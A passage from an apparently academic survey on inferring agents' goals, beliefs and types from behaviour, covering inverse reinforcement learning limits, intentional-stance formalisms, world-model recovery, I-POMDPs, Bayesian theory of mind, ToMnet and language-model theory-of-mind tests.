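The obvious response is to assume something about how rational people are. In 2015, Owain Evans and others inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. Later work that Armstrong and Mindermann cite starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who makes systematic errors.

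Armstrong and Mindermann also favour this approach. People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because observation alone can't establish them, just as Hume thought no "ought" follows from an "is".

Fairly weak assumptions rule out the most absurd pairs. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the two planners that aim for the opposite of their reward. Assuming that rewards depend on what happens, and not directly on which action the person takes, rules out the planner that maximises immediate reward. MacDermott and colleagues excluded actions from their target variables for the same reason. Requiring the planner to respond to its reward rules out the indifferent one. But these assumptions don't settle whether the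 sleeper has a weak will or just likes sleeping late, which an AI would need to know in order to help.

Another response is to look at evidence beyond behaviour. The theorem treats the planner as a rule that maps rewards to policies and ignores how the brain carries it out. If neuroscientists found a brain signal that tracked how good an outcome was, and changing the signal changed what the person pursued, the indifferent planner would be hard to defend. We would still need a convention for the sign of the reward, since the same circuit could be described as maximising a signal or minimising its negative. A natural convention would be to define the goal as whatever the circuit leads the person to pursue.

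Asking people about their goals still requires assumptions. In the formal setting, saying "I wish I got up earlier" is one more action in the policy, and an observer has to assume that it's sincere and well informed. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's reports about their own values change with details such as the order of the questions.

The complexity argument has weak points, some of which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the correct pair could have the shortest code. They reply that in any reasonable language, short programs can turn a policy into a degenerate pair. More importantly, they prove only that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum, and it is still a conjecture that the correct pair is much longer.

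They argue for this on the grounds that a reasonable pair of planner and reward must specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A policy records what people pay, but a planner and reward must also specify how much of each price is a mistake. People from different cultures disagree about what counts as a mistake, and even the same person judges differently on different occasions. The argument is persuasive up to a point, but disagreement about what is rational might also mean that no single pair is correct.

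Another objection is that the shortest program for a person's policy would probably use the fact that people pursue goals, so it might contain something like a planner and a reward. An observer could then look for them there instead of comparing the total lengths of planner-reward pairs. The theorem doesn't rule this out. But the program's parts would be unlabelled, like the environments in AIXI's mixture, and the division that makes the program shortest may not be the one between the person's wishes and mistakes.

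### Predicting an agent somewhere new

An AI that can't identify someone's goal might still be able to predict their choices. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far this is possible in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They reverse the usual IRL problem, because their observer sees the agent's utility but doesn't know how the agent thinks the world works. They make three main assumptions:

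- The agent behaves as if it had a causal model of the world, and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility in that model.
- The agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each of its possible decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.
- The observer has data on what happens after each decision, including the resulting utility, which lies between 0 and 1.

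In one example, a medical AI whose goal is for patients to recover chooses between two treatments. Forty percent of the patients have a certain blood pressure, and for them treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Now suppose a second drug gives every patient that blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose?

The data don't settle which treatment the AI would choose, although treatment 1 seems the obvious answer. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at the new level, so the AI may believe anything about them. The data allow treatment 1 to work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit every observation. In the first, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%, so an AI with this model would choose treatment 1. In the second, treatment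 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so an AI with this model would choose treatment 0.

In general, the observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ if some other decision $d$ is better even in the worst case. When the outcome is simply success or failure and the agent has no other information about the patient, the condition is

$$P_d(z,\text{success})\;-\;\big[P_{d^*}(z,\text{success})+1-P_{d^*}(z)\big]\;>\;0$$

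Here $z$ is the condition that the intervention imposes, $P_d(z,\text{success})$ is how often the condition and success occurred together under decision $d$, and $1-P_{d^*}(z)$ is how often the condition was absent under $d^*$. The bracket assumes that $d^*$ would succeed in every unobserved case. When the observer tries to rule out treatment 0, the left side is $0.4-0.8=-0.4$, so the observer can't rule it out. If 90% of patients already had that level of blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the left side would be $0.9-0.55=0.35$, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1.

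The bound is tight. Whenever the condition fails for every alternative, some model that fits the data would lead the agent to choose $d^*$, so further analysis of the same data can't rule out $d^*$. The next table gives the smallest advantage that the AI might think each treatment has over the other, under different assumptions. A figure above zero would rule out the other treatment, and −1 means that the data provide no information.

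| Situation | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's beliefs may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a close proxy for recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90% of new patients have that blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure works differently, in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

Observing the agent in several environments, or knowing something about the causal structure, narrows the range. An AI developer could therefore get a guarantee that a system won't take some dangerous action under new conditions, if those conditions were common enough in testing. Good behaviour in testing may guarantee nothing about how the system will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

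The proxy row matters most for an observer that doesn't know the agent's goal. The figures are based on the assumption that the AI's own measure shows success in at least 90% of cases where a patient recovers. If the observer can't assume any such connection, both figures fall to −1.

An observer also cannot answer some questions about an agent's attitudes from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair, in the AI's view, if the AI believes the result would have been just as good had the person belonged to a different group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with this belief, so an observer could never establish from behaviour alone that the AI meant to be unfair. They take their results as support for designing and inferring AI systems' world models, since observers can learn so little about them from behaviour alone.

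## Attributing goals and beliefs together

IRL infers an agent's goal when the observer knows how the agent thinks the world works. Bellot and colleagues tried to predict an agent's choices when the observer knows its goal but not its beliefs. An observer that meets an unfamiliar system usually knows neither. McGregor and colleagues let both vary and ask which combinations of goal and beliefs would make sense of everything the system does. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the formal definitions and proofs.

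### Policies and believed worlds

McGregor and colleagues describe a system by a "transducer", which is a policy seen one step at a time. A transducer gives the probability of each possible action. After the system acts and receives an observation, the transducer turns into a new one that covers the rest of the system's behaviour. For example, if a robot's policy is "turn left, then right, then left, and so on", its policy after the first turn is "turn right, then left, and so on". A transducer describes only the system's behaviour, not its inner workings. McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the system would do after observations it never receives.

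A "teleo-environment" is the world as the system supposedly believes it to be, with a goal built in. At each step it takes the system's action and returns an observation, along with a signal that means either "success" or "nothing". The system never receives this signal. The system's supposed aim is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. McGregor and colleagues call it permissible to attribute a teleo-environment to a system if no policy would have a higher probability of success there than the system's own.

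The world an agent believes in need not resemble the real one. Suppose a robot always goes to the top right corner of a grid, but the charger is somewhere else. An observer could say that the robot wants the charger and believes it is in the corner, or that the robot has a correct map and wants to be in the corner. Both attributions are allowed. McGregor and colleagues see this as a strength, because the intentional stance is a choice and an observer can apply it in more than one way. But the difference matters for an AI trying to help the robot, because it should take the robot to the charger under the first attribution and leave it in the corner under the second.

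### Every deterministic policy has a goal

Every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, because all policies do equally well in a world where success never occurs. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask which policies are the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment. They prove that these are exactly the deterministic policies, meaning those that always take the same action after the same history.

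A random policy can't be the only optimal one. If a robot tosses a fair coin and goes left on heads and right on tails, its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for "go left" and "go right". An average can't be higher than both numbers, so at least one of the two deterministic policies does at least as well as tossing the coin. The proof splits any random policy into a mixture of this kind at a point where the policy randomises.

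For the other direction, McGregor and colleagues construct, for any deterministic policy, a world that tests whether a system follows it. At each step this world sends a random observation and gives a success signal with probability 3/4, as long as the system does exactly what the policy prescribes. After any other action, success never occurs again. A system that follows the policy forever is certain to succeed eventually. A system that deviates at its third action gets only three chances, so it has a probability of $(1/4)^3$, or 1/64, of never succeeding. Because the observations are random, every possible sequence has some chance of occurring, so even a system that deviates only after one rare sequence is slightly less likely to succeed.

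Under this attribution, the system in effect believes that it must do exactly what it does or lose its chance of success. This works even for Dennett's lectern, which would have the goal of staying put in a world where movement is penalised. McGregor and colleagues describe the result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Apart from being deterministic, behaviour that a goal can single out has no special feature that a test such as the one in *Agents and Devices* could detect.

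But a test can also penalise long descriptions. The trivial attribution has to contain the whole policy, so it takes at least as long to state as the behaviour itself. Suppose a robot follows a fixed, patternless list of 1,000 moves, each chosen from four options. The list takes 2,000 bits. If it takes another 50 bits to say "success depends on following this list", the trivial attribution takes 2,050 bits. Each extra bit halves a description's weight, so the plain list gets $2^{50}$ times as much weight. The test still accepts a goal that replaces a much longer list of moves, such as reaching a charger wherever someone puts it.

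This is an adequate reply to the theorem, but it has the same weaknesses as the length-based test. The trivial goal scores worse only by a fixed margin, which depends on the programming language. Penalizing length also does little to help choose between the two attributions for the robot in the corner, since both are short.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't rank permissible attributions, and they doubt that trivial attributions will often be useful. They suspect that a ranking might come from the limits on real agents' thinking. They also point out that a person who thinks a jar holds seven biscuits may not believe that the number of biscuits squared is 49. A teleo-environment can't express this difference, because the two beliefs describe the same state of the world.

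### Updating beliefs as if success had not occurred

An observer would like to follow a system's beliefs over time instead of starting again after every step. McGregor and colleagues prove that this is possible when the system's policy is optimal among all policies. After the system acts and receives an observation, the rest of its policy is optimal for an updated version of the same teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' theorem, but it takes account of something the system has not observed, namely that success has not yet occurred. They call this "value-laden filtering". (Filtering means keeping track of the probabilities of something that changes over time.)

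In one example, an agent succeeds at the first step with probability 0.9 and enters world X. If it fails, it enters world Y. Action A brings success in X and action B brings success in Y, but the agent can't tell which world it is in.

An observer using ordinary Bayesian updating would give X a probability of 0.9 and expect the agent to choose A. But a second success in X would be worth nothing to the agent. If each action always works in its own world, choosing A gives a 0.9 probability of at least one success, while choosing B guarantees one. The agent should therefore choose B, as if it were certain of being in Y.

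An observer who took that certainty literally would attribute to the agent a belief that is probably false. McGregor and colleagues show how to avoid this by changing the attributed world so that success can occur only once. Every policy keeps the same overall probability of success, and ordinary Bayesian updating now works. On this account, the agent thinks it is probably in X but has nothing left to gain there, so it chooses the action that would help in Y. The agent behaves the same way on both accounts, so the observer can't tell from its behaviour how likely the agent thinks X is.

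### Agents with limited memory

Real agents with limited memory may do the best they can and still do worse than the best possible policy. McGregor and colleagues model this by comparing a policy only with others in a restricted class. Their example is a version of the absent-minded driver problem from game theory. A driver on a motorway with infinitely many identical exits wants to take the second one, but can't remember whether they have already passed any.

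Without memory, the driver's policy is a single probability $p$ of turning off at each exit. To succeed, the driver has to pass the first exit and take the second, which happens with probability

$$(1-p)\,p$$

This is highest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 0.25. Always turning and never turning both fail. The only optimal policy in this class is therefore random, so a goal can single out a random policy.

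The result about updating also fails. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the updated world is one in which the next exit is the right one, so turning with probability 0.9 would do better than turning with probability 0.5. But the absent-minded driver still turns with probability 0.5, because they don't know that anything has changed. The updated attribution is therefore not permissible, even though the original was.

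Updating is guaranteed to work if, for any two policies in the class, the class also contains the policy that follows one of them until a particular history occurs and then switches to the other. The driver can't make such a switch because it requires recognising the history. McGregor and colleagues also construct a problem in which updating fails for machines with a fixed number of memory states. People have limited memories too, so an observer can't assume that a single set of consistently updated beliefs will explain everything a person does.

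### Beliefs inside a machine

Biehl and Virgo start from a system's inner workings. They consider a machine with an internal state that changes with each input and determines the output. The observer chooses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem with rewards and hidden states about which observations give only partial information. The observer also assigns a belief to each of the machine's internal states, in the form of probabilities for the POMDP's hidden states. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

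1. When an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state is the correct Bayesian update of the previous belief.
2. In every internal state, the machine's output is the optimal action for someone with the assigned belief.

Their example, which uses a decision problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978, shows how the first condition works. The machine's internal state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability that the world is in hidden state 1. Suppose $m=0.5$. Given the machine's output, the POMDP implies that the world will next be in state 1 with probability 0.45. The machine then receives an input that has a probability of 0.9 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' theorem, the new belief should be

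$$\frac{0.45\times0.9}{0.45\times0.9+0.55\times0.4}=0.648$$

For this input, the machine's rule changes $m$ to $\frac95-\frac{72}{5m+60}$, which is also 0.648. The rule is only arithmetic on a number, but it updates $m$ as Bayes' theorem requires.

These conditions require beliefs to be consistent, but the beliefs need not be true. A robot with its map upside down can meet them if it updates the wrong map correctly and acts sensibly on it. However, the updates must be exact, so the definition excludes systems that only approximate Bayes' theorem. Biehl and Virgo also assume that someone has already separated the machine from its surroundings.

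Knowing a machine's inner workings doesn't eliminate trivial attributions. For any deterministic machine, the observer can suppose a world whose hidden state always matches the machine's internal state, with a reward for whatever output the machine produces in that state. Under this interpretation, the machine is always certain of the hidden state and always chooses the best action. Knowing the inner workings does limit which beliefs the observer can attribute, since a machine with ten internal states can have at most ten different beliefs. But the observer still needs a reason to prefer one consistent interpretation to another.

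### Recovering an agent's model of the world

An observer can learn much more about an agent's beliefs if the agent will pursue many goals on request. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's policy.

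Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent always sees the full state. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so the gridworld would qualify only if runs didn't end at the charger or the door. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain cell and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible. Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent plans or has consistent preferences.

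The observer finds each transition probability by offering the agent a choice. Suppose that moving up from the centre of a slippery grid works with probability 0.8. The observer tells the robot to achieve either of these goals:

- Move up now, then try "up" from the centre ten times, with at most 7 successes.
- Move down now, then try "up" from the centre ten times, with more than 7 successes.

The chance of more than 7 successes is 0.68, so a robot that chooses the more likely goal moves down. The observer then raises the threshold from 7 to 8. The chance of at most 8 successes is 0.62, so the robot moves up. The switch at 8 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.8. The observer needs to see only the robot's first move each time, and can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

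If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ is the estimate, the error satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Ten tries correspond to a depth of 21, so for an optimal robot the error is at most 0.13. With 1,000 tries, it is at most 0.013. Even a robot with a tenth of the best possible success rate would give an estimate within 0.04 if it could handle goals of that length. Rare events are harder to recover. If a floor tile collapses once in a thousand steps, the error after 1,000 tries could be about as large as the probability of a collapse, so the recovered model might leave it out.

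The result requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the next state, its policy puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

An experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the recovered models. The models' average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

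The main form of the theorem recovers facts about the real environment because it measures the agent's competence in that environment. To recover the agent's beliefs, Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent is competent by the standards of its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model. If the robot believed that moving up worked only 60% of the time, it would switch at 6 out of 10, and the observer would discover this false belief.

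This avoids the trivial attributions because the observer decides what counts as success. In McGregor and colleagues' framework, the observer can invent a new goal to explain any action, whereas here a single model of the world has to explain the agent's choices for many goals the observer has specified. The method depends on the agent pursuing those goals. If the robot misunderstood its instructions or had other aims, the procedure would still produce probabilities, but they might not be what the robot believes.

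The method doesn't require access to the agent's inner workings, but it can miss knowledge that the agent uses badly. Richens and colleagues suggest that probes of the agent's internal activity might find such knowledge. They also caution that recovering a model from the policy shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. It is also unclear what an agent would have to learn about parts of the world it can't see.

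*Robust agents learn causal world models*, by Richens and Everitt, concludes that any agent that adapts well to a sufficiently wide range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, however it was trained or built. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than achieving new goals in a fixed environment. For example, suppose a heater and its indicator light always come on together. A robot could achieve any goal in that room without knowing which one controls the other. If someone disconnected them, the robot would need to know this.

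Both results suit an AI system that takes instructions or that researchers can test under many conditions. A person already has goals, and an observer can't replace them with a long series of either-or tasks. The observer could ask the person to imagine such tasks, but would then have to assume that the answers were honest and that the person would really choose that way.

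## Describing types of agent: nested models and learned models

Agents differ in what they want and believe, what they can see and do, and how deeply they reason about one another. An observer can describe these differences with predefined types, or it can learn from experience what kinds of agent exist.

### Types, frames and nested beliefs

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first appeared in 2005) defines types of agent using POMDPs, the decision problems with hidden states that Biehl and Virgo used to interpret machines. A POMDP specifies the possible world states, the agent's possible actions and observations, the probabilities of each next state and observation, and the reward for each action in each state.

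In the tiger game, a standard example, a player faces two doors. One hides a tiger, and opening it loses the player 100 points. The other hides a prize worth 10. The player can open a door, or give up 1 point to listen for a growl, and hears it from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, the player should think the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. Opening the right-hand door would then be worth $0.85\times10-0.15\times100=-6.5$ points on average, so the player should listen again. After a second growl from the left, the probability is 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is worth 6.7 points on average.

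A player's type consists of its belief and its frame. The belief here is the probability that the tiger is on the left. The frame covers what the player can do and observe, how its actions and senses work, its rewards, and how it adds up rewards over time. Two players with the same frame may act differently because they have heard different growls. A fuller type could include processor speed and memory, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi left this to later work.

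An interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) pairs each state of the world with a model of the other player, so the observer has beliefs about both the tiger and the other player. An intentional model is a type, together with the assumption that the player chooses the best action for that type. A subintentional model is a rule without a goal, such as choosing every action equally often. After each turn, the observer updates its beliefs in four steps:

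1. It solves each model to find out what the other player would have done.
2. It predicts how the two players' actions changed the world.
3. It works out what the other player would have observed, and how this would have changed that player's beliefs.
4. It gives more weight to the combinations that best predicted its own observation.

Suppose both players listen and the observer hears a growl from the left. The observer then believes with probability $0.85^2+0.15^2=0.745$ that the other player heard the same, and so probably also thinks the tiger is on the left.

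The observer can consider both kinds of model, so it could conclude that the other "player" is better described by a rule without a goal. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi were considering priors based on the length of the shortest program, which would make this comparison similar to the universal version of *Agents and Devices*. But in their worked example, the observer already knows everything about the other player except its belief.

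The other player may also have a model of the observer, which may contain a model of the other player, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this regress by building the models from the bottom up. A level-0 player treats the other's actions as noise in the environment. A level-1 player models the other as level 0, and a level-2 player can model the other as level 1.

An example from the two-player game shows how the level matters. Whenever either player opens a door, it creaks and the tiger's position is randomly reset. This example assumes that players never mishear creaks, though in the original game they sometimes do. The other player listens for two turns. On the first, it hears a growl from the left. On the second, the observer opens a door, and the other player hears a creak and another growl from the left.

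- A level-0 player ignores the creak. If it allows for a 20% chance of a new random position each turn, it now thinks the tiger is on the left with probability 0.95. Looking one turn ahead, it opens the right door.
- A level-1 player takes the creak to mean that the observer opened a door. The first growl is now worthless, so the probability is only 0.85, and the player listens again.

A level-1 observer expects the other player to be at level 0, so it predicts that this player will open the right door. A level-2 observer can consider what the other player thinks the observer did, so it can predict that a level-1 player will listen. If the level-1 observer sees the other player listening, it might wrongly conclude that the player has poor hearing or an unusual fear of tigers. A model that underestimates how deeply someone reasons can thus distort the description of their abilities and goals.

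Deeper models quickly require more computation. An observer at level $l$ who considers $M$ models at each level has to solve about $M^l$ POMDPs. With ten models per level, that means 10 at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 100,000 at level 5, and even one POMDP can be very hard to solve. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) uses random samples to represent the beliefs at each level. This reduces the computation needed to track beliefs, but doesn't address the number of possible policies.

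With one turn left, a level-1 observer in the original game does no better than one that treats the other player as noise, but it does better with three turns. After hearing a growl from the left and no creak on its first turn, it predicts that the other player will listen next with probability 0.966, whereas the noise model always gives 0.8. But an observer at any finite level may fail to predict a player who reasons more deeply, and removing the limit on levels brings back the grain of truth problem.

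### How people infer beliefs and desires

I-POMDPs specify how an observer should reason about others, and psychologists have tested whether people reason similarly. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals and asked which goal it was pursuing. Their model used Bayes' theorem to infer the dot's goal, on the assumption that the dot usually took efficient routes.

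The best version, which allowed the goal to change, correlated at 0.97 with people's answers, where 1 is a perfect linear match. But a simple rule, that the goal is probably whatever the dot last moved towards, scored 0.96. The two differed mainly when the dot had gone around a wall instead of through a gap in it. People remembered the detour and thought one goal nearly twice as likely as another, while the rule gave both about the same probability. In a second experiment, people judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point on its path. The changing-goal model scored 0.95, the rule 0.91, and a model with one fixed goal 0.57.

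The 2009 model assumed that the dot knew the whole maze. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) dropped this assumption. In its main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. There are three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots, one of them hidden behind a building. He sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and looks behind the building, where he finds the Lebanese truck. He then goes back to the Korean truck.

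People who watched this thought he wanted Mexican food most, Korean next and Lebanese least, even though the Mexican truck never appeared in the scene. They also thought he had expected to find it in the far spot.

The model, called Bayesian theory of mind, treats the student as solving a POMDP, and infers his beliefs and desires together:

$$P(B,D,V,S\mid A)\ \propto\ P(A\mid B_1,D)\;P(B_1\mid V,B_0)\;P(V\mid S)\;P(B_0,D,S)$$

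From right to left, the factors are the prior for his initial belief $B_0$, his desires $D$ and the situation $S$; the probability that he sees $V$ in that situation; the probability that seeing $V$ changes his belief to $B_1$; and the probability that he then takes action $A$. $B$ stands for both beliefs. The full model repeats this calculation along his path, with a small penalty for each step. It is a special case of an I-POMDP, in which a level-1 observer watches a level-0 agent.

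The observer has to infer beliefs and desires together, because a stronger desire can explain the same walk with a weaker belief. For example, suppose Korean food is worth 5 to the student, Mexican food is worth 8, and the detour subtracts 2. If he doesn't want Lebanese food, the detour makes sense only if he thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance of finding the Mexican truck. If Mexican food is worth 15 to him, he only needs to think the chance is above one in five.

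Baker and colleagues compared the full model with two simplified versions and a formula based only on the direction of movement. In one experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In another, 176 people inferred the locations of three hidden food carts from the path of someone whose preferences they knew. The table gives each model's correlation with people's answers.

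| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement formula matched the full model on beliefs, although its predictions mostly fell into two clusters and it needed separately fitted weights for each experiment. The full model's advantage is clearest for the hidden carts. In one scenario, the agent looks at the north spot, then the west one, then goes back north. People and the model both inferred that the second-favourite cart was in the north. The favourite was probably in the west but closed, which would explain why the agent turned back.

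The model's scores for desires are less impressive than they look. It captured broad patterns, such as what people conclude when someone checks the far spot and comes back. But the scenarios fell into seven types, and within a type the model predicted almost none of the small differences in people's desire ratings. The researchers also left out five of the original 78 scenarios because they showed behavior no rational agent would produce, whereas an AI would have to deal with people who behave irrationally.

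All these figures measure agreement with human judgements, and people can be wrong about each other. Baker and colleagues suggest that we may assume others are rational when they aren't. Even so, Bayesian theory of mind describes precisely enough to test some of the shared assumptions about rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann thought an observer would need.

### Learning what kinds of agent exist

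Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network, ToMnet, to predict agents without building in an assumption that they plan rationally. ToMnet summarises each agent in two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that it learns to compute:

$$e_{\text{char}}=\sum_j f(\tau_j),\qquad e_{\text{mental}}=g(\tau_{\text{now}},\,e_{\text{char}})$$

The character embedding, $e_{\text{char}}$, combines the agent's behaviour in past episodes $\tau_j$. The mental-state embedding, $e_{\text{mental}}$, depends on $e_{\text{char}}$ and the agent's behaviour so far in the current episode, $\tau_{\text{now}}$. A third part of the network uses both embeddings to predict what the agent will do next. The embeddings contain what ToMnet has learned about this particular agent, whereas its trained weights apply to agents in general.

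The researchers trained separate versions on different populations in gridworlds of 11 by 11 cells:

- Random agents each had fixed probabilities for their actions. ToMnet learned to estimate these almost as well as the exact Bayesian calculation.
- Planning agents each had a favourite among four objects. For some, moving was expensive, so they usually took the nearest object. One past episode was enough for ToMnet to start telling the two kinds apart.
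- Neural-network agents came in three kinds: blind with a memory, sighted without a memory, and sighted with a memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these and was then able to predict another 120 that it had never met.

ToMnet also revealed a distinction the researchers hadn't known about. Among the sighted agents without memory, some explored by keeping a wall on their left and others by keeping it on their right.

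Rabinowitz and colleagues then adapted the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with children. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs says that Sally will look in the basket. In the gridworld version, an agent sees its favourite object, then has to visit another cell before returning for it. When it reaches that cell, the objects may swap places. The agent can see only two cells in each direction, so if the swap happens further away, it heads back to where the object used to be.

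ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including the swap, but still predicted that the agent would return to the old location. The pattern was similar when the training data contained no swaps. ToMnet's predictions were less sharp than the agents' actual behaviour, since it predicted that distant swaps would have some effect.

This shows that ToMnet could predict behaviour based on false beliefs, but not that it represented beliefs. A network could make similar predictions if it had learned only that agents react to nearby changes and ignore distant ones. In a further experiment, ToMnet learned to predict the agents' beliefs explicitly, but it needed the agents' reports of their beliefs as training data. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubted that this method would scale to the real world, where an observer has much less access to what others believe.

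*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes two successors, Trait-ToM and ToMnet-G, which keep ToMnet's three-part design. The 2026 system *Artificial Empathy*, by Kuhn and colleagues, is also a learned model but has more built-in structure, so an observer knows which part of it represents the other agent's values.

### Language models and theory-of-mind tests

Language models learn about people mainly from text, and researchers usually test the models' theory of mind with stories and questions. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, on more than 8,000 items covering 46 kinds of task. The models performed unevenly, with persistent weaknesses in particular areas. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results may understate what the best current ones can do.

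A good score can be hard to interpret. The Sally-Anne story is famous, so a model might answer "in the basket" because it was trained on many similar stories. If the box is made of glass and Sally can see the ball when she returns, the right answer becomes "in the box". A model that still answers "in the basket" has probably matched the story to a familiar pattern without working out what Sally can see.

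*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats this as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to. It describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories that make it especially hard to track who believes what. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance on these stories, but both models date from 2024. On another test, which uses role-playing models that state their thoughts before they speak, even strong models did worse than people, particularly on false beliefs.

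Researchers disagree about how to read this evidence. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) cites works titled *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* and *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks*. Both titles could be true, since a model may do well on standard stories and badly on altered ones. *Beyond Sally-Anne* proposes a test based on Schelling points, which are choices that people converge on without communicating. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) instead tries to define theory of mind.

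Even a perfect score on the story tests would leave much of the observer's task untested, because a story names the characters and usually describes what each of them saw. An observer watching an unfamiliar system has to work out from its behaviour which agents are present and what each has seen. Success with human characters also wouldn't show that a model could describe an agent with unusual senses or goals.

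### Defining types or learning them

Defined types are easier to interpret than learned ones. In an I-POMDP, an agent's beliefs, rewards and senses have separate places in the model, so an AI trying to help the agent could tell which part to consult. ToMnet's embeddings have no such labels. In the simplest worlds, an embedding of two numbers clearly grouped agents by their favourite object. For the neural-network agents, structure was hard to see in an embedding of eight numbers until the researchers limited how much information it could carry. Some of the numbers then represented the kind of agent, and others its favourite object.

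Bayesian theory of mind explains all behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, even behaviour that comes from a habit or a simple rule, so its attributions can be clearly labelled but wrong. ToMnet could predict the behaviour of blind agents and wall-followers because it didn't assume that agents plan efficiently.

Defined and learned models have different weaknesses with unfamiliar agents. A defined model can work out what a rational agent would do in a new building without training examples, but the agent has to fit one of the model's types. A learned model can discover types that nobody thought of, but it depends on the agents in its training data. When Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on one population of random agents and tested it on another, its predictions were less accurate than for the population it was trained on. Training on a mixture of populations helped only with the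 kinds of agent in the mixture. An AI trained on simulated agents could therefore be badly wrong about people, and one trained on people could be wrong about other machines.

The two approaches can also be combined. Baker and colleagues suggest that neural networks could learn fast approximations to the Bayesian calculations, which would reduce the computation a defined model needs without extending the range of agents it covers. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest adding mild assumptions about agents to ToMnet, which might help a learned model handle unfamiliar agents if the assumptions are true of them.

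Both approaches need the agents to be identified in advance. An I-POMDP starts with a list of the other agents and their possible actions. In the maze experiments, Baker and colleagues told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, though they suggested that their framework might be extended to infer whether something is an intentional agent. ToMnet receives records that already separate one agent's actions from everything else, and its designers left the distinction between animate and inanimate things to future work. I-POMDPs come closest to detection because the observer can find that a subintentional model explains a supposed agent's behavior best, and so discover that it has no goal. But someone still has to choose which part of the world the models should explain.

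## Finding agents when no boundary is given

The test in *Agents and Devices* needs a record of a system's inputs and outputs, IRL needs states and actions, and the causal method needs a list of variables. A physical world has only a state and a law that turns it into the next state. An observer starting from physics would have to find the inputs, outputs and variables itself.

John Conway's Game of Life, published in 1970, illustrates the difficulty. It is a cellular automaton, a toy universe made of cells that all follow the same rule. The cells form an infinite square grid, and each is either live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes. A glider, a pattern of five live cells, shifts one cell diagonally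 every four steps.

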